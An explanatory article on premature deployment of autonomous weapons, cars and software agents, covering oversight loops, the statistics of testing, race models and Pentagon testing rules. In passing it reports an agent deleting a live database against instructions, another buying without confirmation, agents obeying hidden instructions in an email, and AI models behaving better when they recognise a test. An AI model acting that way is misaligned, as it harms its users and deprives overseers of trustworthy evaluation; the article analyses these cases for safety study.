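# Premature Deployment of Autonomous Systems and Responsibility for Their Failures

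## What it means to deploy an autonomous system too early

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Armies use such systems to shoot down missiles, taxi companies to carry passengers, and offices to write code and file expenses. Deployment is premature when an organization puts a system into real use before there is adequate evidence of how it behaves under those conditions. If the system then kills someone or wipes out a company's records, people ask whether its owners should have waited and who should be held responsible for the harm.

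### What the machine decides

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2016) counts any system that performs a task on its own once activated as autonomous. This broad definition includes toasters and thermostats as well as aircraft autopilots. The hard cases are machines that, unlike toasters, choose among actions and can hurt people by choosing badly.

For a weapon, the decision at issue is the choice of target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is a ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them in automatic mode. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular formation of enemy tanks, because a person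 chose that formation. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, because the operator has chosen only a class of targets and nobody has chosen the individual tanks.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this definition as close to those of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and treats it as broad enough to cover equipment that has been in service for decades. Yet Scharre, using nearly the same wording, wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Noah Tan, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), finds no agreement on what the term means. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, want it to cover both the drones in a fleet and the software that assigns their targets. The official wording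 may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

For a car, the decisions are when to steer, brake and accelerate. The engineering body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, from Level 3 upward the system does all the driving while it is engaged, although at Level 3 the human must still take over on request. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat is a clear example of an autonomous car. SAE International sets the level by the role the design gives the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. For example, a driver who ignores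 the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

A software agent chooses steps toward a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which the program plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats. For example, someone asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, picks an expense category and submits the claim. When the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the limit, the agent doesn't have the limit, so it asks for and gets permission to look up the expense policy. The program chooses everything apart from the goal and that permission.

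### Approving and watching

Engineers describe a person's role in running an autonomous system as in, on or out of the "loop". A person *in* the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person *on* the loop, such as a member of a missile crew or the safety driver in a test car, supervises the machine while it acts and can stop it. When the human is *out* of the loop, nobody can step in before the task ends.

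In practice, these arrangements differ in how long a failing system can keep acting before a person corrects it. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do in that time. If the machine must stop and wait for approval, the damage ends with one bad action. If a supervisor has to notice the error, understand it and react, the machine keeps going in the meantime. A car moving at 40 miles an hour travels almost 120 feet if the supervisor takes two seconds to respond. In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

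Approval is a weaker safeguard when people stop reading what they approve, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can instead present a whole plan for approval and then carry it out while the user watches. This moves the user from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", supervising the work. Experienced users also shift toward supervision on their own, checking fewer individual actions but interrupting more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check replaced user approval of each action as the default on several paid plans in August 2026.

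According to Scharre, an operator has effective control of a system when they can predict what it will do, including where it will fail, and can correct it when it does. An organization that deploys early cannot predict the system's behavior well, so it often relies on the supervisor to correct unexpected failures. Whether that works depends largely on whether the supervisor has enough time and information to intervene.

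### Too early for what?

Whether a deployment is premature depends on the use as much as on the machine. A self-driving car may be ready for a closed track but not for a crowded street. Labels like "prototype" or "pilot" do not change whether a system is ready for its use. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, even if it came from a prototyping effort. A deployment can also become premature years after a sound release, when the system's owner rewrites the software or sends the system somewhere new.

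Nobody can test a system in every situation, so "adequate" evidence has to mean less than complete evidence. Delay can also be harmful. When Scharre wrote, human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, so delaying a safer car would have led to more deaths. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a failure could do. An agent that can delete a hospital's records needs more evidence behind it than one that sorts holiday photos, and the Pentagon's policy likewise ties the required testing to the consequences of an unintended attack. Applying this standard takes judgment, so people who agree on every fact about a system may still disagree about whether its owners should have released it.

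Failure despite adequate testing can look much like premature deployment from the outside. Scharre argues that in complex systems, whose parts affect one another quickly and in ways nobody foresaw, accidents can become rarer but never disappear. A fleet of vehicles with a very low failure rate will still have a crash if it drives far enough.

The other is deliberate misuse, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, separates from malfunctions. When a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank and it does, the agent has done what its user wanted. Better evidence about its reliability would not have prevented the harm, though there may be a separate complaint about its safeguards. An attack by an outsider is different because it makes the agent do something its owner never wanted, such as forwarding private messages because an email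 in the inbox contained hidden instructions. Attackers are part of the conditions of use, as enemy jamming and decoys are in war, so releasing an agent without checking how it copes with them can be premature.

### The trouble with hindsight

After an accident, the warning signs look obvious. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A failure also does not prove that deployment was premature, because even a system with an acceptably low failure rate can be expected to fail occasionally if it is used enough.

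Suppose that 80 of 100 new systems were adequately tested and 20 were deployed too early. If 5% of the adequately tested systems and 25% of the premature ones fail badly in their first year, there will be four failures in the first group and five in the second. A failure therefore raises the probability that a system was deployed too early from 20% to about 56%. That is evidence of premature deployment but far from proof, since four of the nine failed systems were adequately tested. The other 15 premature systems had no serious failure that year, but their owners were lucky, and a clean first year does not show that the decision to deploy was sound.

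The fair test is what the people who released the system knew, or could have found out, at the time. If only actual knowledge counted, they could escape blame by not checking the system for problems. But "could have found out" needs limits, because almost anything can be discovered with unlimited time and money. A reasonable reading covers checks that required modest time and money relative to the harm at stake, such as reading reports of earlier incidents or trying the system for a week with the people who would use it.

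*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three failures to which the test for premature deployment can be applied. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Each system had looked capable in internal assessments. This gap between assessment and use suggests that the systems may have been deployed too early, but to call any of the three deployments premature, we would also need to know what the assessments covered and whether a modest extra check would have exposed the fault.

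### Two kinds of testing

In developmental testing, the builder's engineers check whether the system meets its specification, usually in controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, describes operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees tests of major weapons. The same law bars the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, so the official who judges the product has no stake in having built it. Under DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, realistic testing involves typical operators and maintainers,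 a credible enemy, equipment that matches what the factory will ship, and a run through the whole mission.

A system can pass the first kind of test and still fail in use. One reason is that its specification left something out, and the system follows it in a situation its builders had not pictured. Small changes in conditions can be enough to cause a failure. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "end my plan".

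Opponents make this worse by looking for situations the builders missed. Users can also cause problems, because a recruit with a week's training doesn't know which settings to leave alone, as an engineer with two years on the system would. Interactions with other machines can cause further surprises, and these are hard to test for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays a warning from the Cooperative AI Foundation that commercial secrecy can get in the way when companies try to test how their agents behave together. Unlike trucks or missiles, AI models may also recognize that they are being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good behavior in the test may not carry over.

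Two agents with the same average score can also differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 80% on ten tasks. Agent A always succeeds at eight of them and always fails at the other two. Agent B succeeds at every task four times out of five, at random. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36. A user can learn to keep Agent A away from its two bad tasks, but can't predict when Agent B will fail. Their measure of reliability combines this kind of consistency with robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

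### Who answers, and in what sense

Many people make decisions that affect an autonomous system before it fails. The designer decides what it will do and what its limits are. The tester chooses the test conditions, and an approving official decides that the results are good enough. A commander, or a manager in civilian life, chooses where and when to use the system, and an operator runs it and may have a chance to stop it. The company sets the budget and schedule, and the state buys the weapon or licenses the car.

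The people who test autonomous weapons and those who use them depend on one another's honesty. The Department of Defense tells commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and operator training. A commander who sends a weapon into untested conditions has made a new decision and is responsible for it, but staying within the approved limits means relying on evidence that other people gathered and that the commander may be unable to check.

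"Responsible" also has at least four meanings, and a person can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. In a hypothetical case, an army buys a self-driving truck. Testers try it only on desert roads, and one of them writes a memo noting that it hasn't been tested around pedestrians. The approving official clears the truck for all roads without reading the memo. A commander, trusting the clearance, sends it through a town, where it kills a woman crossing the street. The soldier supervising it had two seconds to react.

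Moral blame depends on what each person knew, could have known and could control, so most of it falls on the official. Criminal guilt requires a court, a defined offense and proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually of intent, recklessness or serious negligence. An unread memo may not meet that standard, in which case nobody is guilty of a crime. Civil liability is a duty to pay compensation, and it has a lower standard of proof. In many places the maker of a defective product must pay even if no one proves carelessness, so the woman's family might recover money from the manufacturer, or from the state if the law lets them sue it. The army can remove the commander without a trial because her superiors have lost confidence in her.

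When an autonomous system fails, an official can be to blame without anyone being guilty of a crime, even if the manufacturer pays and the commander loses her job. Arguments about autonomous systems often go wrong when one person means blame by "responsibility" and another means guilt. The law of war adds command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. Some philosophers also hold that autonomous systems can open a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible for a serious harm.

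Mathematical models can show how much testing would be needed to support a claim that a system is safe. Test and operating records can show how often systems fail in the conditions they cover. Investigations and court cases can show what particular people knew before a particular failure, and experiments can measure how people supervise machines and assign blame. Law, philosophy and fiction are relevant to who should be held responsible, but they can't be used to estimate how often a machine will fail.

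## Mathematical models of testing and of early deployment

A long period of operation without failure is some evidence that a system is safe. Statistical methods can measure the strength of that evidence, which is usually weaker than people expect.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose engineers put a system through *n* independent trials and it passes every one. If its true failure rate is *p* per trial, it had a chance of 1 − *p* of passing each trial and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing them all. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

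(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". A drone that has landed safely 100 times in a row might still crash on 3% of its landings. Lowering the bound to one crash in a million landings would take three million landings without a crash.

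The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in *n* trials at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this drone is safe enough, which also depends on what there was reason to believe about the drone before the first landing.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

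By then, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a death rate as high as 231 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The belief that the cars were safer than that had to rest on evidence other than the death count.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a crash rate takes less driving to measure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Peter Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He estimated that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. His method works if driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that almost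 never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Most people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, and showing this is harder than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the cars about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so the gap of 25 deaths is only two and a half times the ordinary scatter. In a tenth of the distance, the gap would be smaller than the scatter.

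Halving the safety improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the test miles needed, because the difference from the human death rate shrinks while the random variation stays about the same. For cars that are 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's figure is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100-car fleet. The human benchmark would also change during that time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

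In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that a fleet of 10,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and she concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Waymo's robotaxis have since driven a distance of that order, but in commercial service, after the decision to deploy. The strongest statistical evidence about deaths therefore comes too late to inform the first release, and whoever approves that release has to rely on other evidence.

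### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

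Also in 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar claim. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

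Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem, such as plotting how a program's failure rate falls during debugging and extending the trend. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Extending that trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the failure rate an airliner needs, and that the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

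The reliability gained from redundancy depends on how often the redundant programs fail together. In one design, three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Programmers, however, tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate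 the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system handles inputs infrequently. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that handles one input a month would need about 16 days of testing, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it with evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system runs *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a 10% chance of 9,000 more. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of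 testing. An observer who wants such confidence sooner must start with most of it and justify it on other grounds.

A good track record supplies little of that prior confidence. If a company's methods have produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Those odds are encouraging for a payroll program, but an 8% chance of falling short is high for an autopilot.

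These limits apply to extreme claims. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support modest ones. Rob Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Britain's defence research laboratory, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. British nuclear guidelines did not let engineers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate protection as well. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of that size.

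The safety of driverless cars is near the limit of what testing can measure. At 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli call anything below one failure per 10 million hours "ultrareliable", so a car several times safer than a human driver would fall in the range where they considered testing hopeless. But they had in mind tests on ten copies of an aircraft computer, and a car company can accumulate hours much faster by putting thousands of cars on the road.

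### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these calculations assume three things: the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test conditions resemble real use. These assumptions are doubtful even in ordinary testing. For example, if a hundred cars with identical software drive the same sunny streets, their miles are not independent, because a fault triggered by fog would go undetected in all of them.

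A software update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of clean miles goes back to zero. The 100-car fleet drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If its engineers update the software monthly, no version gets enough clean miles to rule out a death rate about 150 times the human one. In practice most of the code survives an update, so the old miles still provide some evidence about the new version. How much they provide depends on how well the engineers understand the side effects of the change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system.

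When there is an adversary, test conditions no longer represent real ones. A drone might mistake one camouflage pattern in ten million for a tank. Testing it on a million random patterns would probably not expose the fault, and the tester could truthfully report an excellent result. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every school bus in the area, and the drone would then be wrong nearly every time. The errors would also stop being independent, since each success would encourage the enemy to try again. An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test causes a similar mismatch even without an enemy.

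A system that keeps learning after release can violate all three assumptions. It changes with every trip, so the car on the road in June differs from the one that passed the test in January. Each trial influences the next, so the trials are not independent, and a system that learned on a test track may have adapted to that track. Butler and Finelli remark that a failure rate that varies with time requires even more testing than a constant one, because testers must estimate it separately for each point in time. A developer can avoid these problems by freezing the program before the test and releasing the frozen version. Any later retraining then counts as an update.

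### Simulation and safety cases

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with other methods, including simulation. A simulator can run hundreds of millions of miles quickly, and its operators can concentrate on dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and rerun every test after each update. But a simulated run without failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. To apply the result to real streets, developers have to assume that the simulated cameras and pedestrians behave like real ones, and that the scenarios include the situations that will cause failures in practice. A hazard that nobody thought of will be missing from both the simulator and the car's design.

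A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine test results with design analysis, mathematical proofs and the records of similar products. The developer must write down the assumptions where critics can find them, but the conclusion still depends on those assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may leave out something about the world.

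Suppose a safety case concludes that a system will fail once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false, in which case the system will fail once in 10,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one failure in a million hours, a thousand times worse than the safety case claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a false assumption. Such doubt is reasonable. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough for approval "are so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to wickedness.

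### Teams in a race

If the evidence before release is always incomplete, someone has to decide when to stop gathering it, often while competing with others who are making the same choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this competition. They were thinking of a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say the model also fits other technology races where coming first brings a large advantage.

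In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

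Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Both start at full safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth about 1, so the team gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same for the same reason. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because a team's victory is more likely to end in disaster. Both teams stop lowering their safety at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

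The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would at full safety, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would be better off if both had kept their precautions, but neither can gain by restoring them alone.

The general formula for this case is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows a few examples calculated with this formula and with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams.

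| Teams (*n*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually means more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

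More surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row of the table when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to stay in contention. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so two evenly matched teams will race with almost none.

### Later work on racing

The race model leaves out a good deal. Each team chooses once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Second place wins nothing, though the second company to sell a driverless car may do very well. In the model, a disaster is also never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival.

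Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) changed that last assumption and got a different result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they modeled two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligent AI and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they allowed the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. Both states race if the harm is small enough and pause out of self-interest if it is large enough. In between, in some cases each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

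Whether a model lets firms respond to one another matters just as much. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms whose progress adds to a shared risk of disaster. Once a firm stops, it cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going on, both stop in time. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists allow firms to pause and resume. Low risk then leads to racing, high risk to restraint, and intermediate risk to either. A firm that can hide its latest progress has more reason to abandon restraint.

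This result is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single, final choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to restraint with restraint. A regulator could therefore reasonably want companies to disclose pauses but still worry about publishing a ranking of who is ahead. Seeing a rival stop does not always help, since at intermediate levels of trust each firm in *Racing to Ruin* may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

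Researchers disagree about whether restraint by one side reduces the total danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision about when to move. If the rival will press ahead regardless, holding back gives up the prize without removing the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so holding back does provide some safety. Researchers agree more about the effect of the number of competitors. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes, also shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

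People do not behave exactly like the teams in any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe moves either.

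Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These patterns are consistent with the idea that when one competitor cuts corners, its rivals become more likely to do the same. But the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

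The models' most important gap for studying premature deployment is that their payoffs leave out everyone outside the race. The builder of a superintelligence might die in a disaster it causes, so the builder has some reason to be careful. A company loses money and reputation if its delivery robot injures a pedestrian, but the most serious harm, such as the loss of a leg, falls on the pedestrian. The temptation to release ordinary products early can therefore be stronger than in these models unless the law makes the company pay. A fixed deadline, such as those the Pentagon sets, can also discourage testing, even without a rival.

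### The cost of waiting

Waiting for more evidence can also kill people. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and her colleague David Groves, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 scenarios (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*). Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

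A simplified version shows how early release saves lives. Suppose 35,000 people a year die in crashes and driverless cars take over a fifth of all driving on release. Human drivers would have killed 7,000 people a year in that fifth, so cars that are 10% safer save 700 lives a year and cars that are 75% safer save 5,250. If the cars need ten years to improve from 10% to 75% whether or not the public is using them, releasing them now saves 7,000 more lives than waiting until they reach 75%. If experience on public roads cuts that time to five years, releasing them now saves almost 30,000 more over the same ten years.

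Over three quarters of the benefit in this example therefore depends on cars improving faster because the public is using them. RAND gives that as a reason for early release, and Kalra compared it to letting teenagers drive so they can become good drivers. The faster improvement is plausible, since more cars on the road encounter more unusual situations. But a company can also learn from supervised test cars and simulation, and the more it learns that way, the less it needs the public to take part.

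But if the cars are actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers and nobody notices, early release causes 7,000 additional deaths over the ten years. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves's worry that an unprepared public might react to early deaths by putting the technology "on ice for 20 years". In the example, a 20-year ban that began with the early release would keep the cars off the road through the second decade, when cars released after a ten-year wait would have saved 52,500 people.

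RAND's two studies are also in tension. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing from death counts that a car is 10% safer than a human driver would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so a rule that permits release at 10% cannot depend on that kind of proof. A defender of early release can answer that a sensible decision doesn't require 95% confidence. If the best estimate is that the cars are 10% safer, releasing them saves lives on average, and waiting for proof leaves the driving to humans, who kill more people. This is a good answer if the estimate is made honestly, but the estimate usually comes from the company that wants to sell the cars, and competition gives that company reasons to be optimistic.

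The effect on safety also depends on whose driving the cars replace. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, and alcohol is a factor in about two fifths of fatal crashes. A car that is 10% safer than that average may be more dangerous than a careful, sober driver, who would then be less safe after switching. Some people may also accept fewer deaths from machines than from human drivers. Commenting on the RAND study in Medical Xpress (2017), an injury researcher named Morrison listed "people's tolerance for machine error versus human error" among the things that statistics cannot settle.

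The argument for early deployment is strongest for cars because human driving kills many people and those deaths are well counted. Filing expenses causes no comparable harm, so delaying an office agent that does it by a month is mostly an inconvenience. Applying the argument to an autonomous weapon would require an estimate of how many civilians soldiers would have killed in the same engagements, and armies rarely have a figure as reliable as the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving.

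Staged release, in which use widens only after good results at the previous step, is a middle course between releasing a car to everyone and keeping it off the road. Kalra and Paddock recommend something like it, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. By the same arithmetic, a pilot of a hundred cars running nonstop would cover about 22 million miles in a year. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, they will probably kill no one. If they are ten times as deadly, they will kill two or three people on average, with only about a 9% chance of killing no one. A small fleet can therefore reveal that a car is far more dangerous than a human driver before it reaches millions of people, but it cannot distinguish a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous.

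## Military testing rules and the pressure to field faster

People release autonomous systems on incomplete evidence, so it matters who makes the decision and what evidence they must see first. In the US military, Directive 3000.09 sets the tests and approvals an autonomous weapon needs before a unit can use it. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is separate from the service buying the weapon, checks the testing of major weapons. Since 2025, Pentagon leaders have cut DOT&E by about half and pushed the services to adopt AI much faster, arguing that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

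### From design to fielding

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials in a senior review before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's head of research in the first review and its head of acquisition in the second.

The first review takes place while the weapon exists mostly on paper. The officials verify that its design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, that there is a plan for testing it, and that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase doesn't require a person to control the weapon manually. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research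 Service, who reads it as allowing a person to study the area, decide to launch the weapon and leave the rest to the machine.

The Department of Defense requires developmental and operational tests of autonomous weapons, which must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers playing the enemy might jam a drone's radio link, set out decoys, watch how it reacts, and then try something else. An opponent who adapts this way is more likely to find a rare weakness than random trials are. The testers must also look for behavior that nobody designed, attack the software, and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves.

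The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that failures will be rare and limited. The department says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 trials without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. Few programs could afford that many trials against an opponent who adapts, so the approving officials have to rely partly on simulation and their own judgment.

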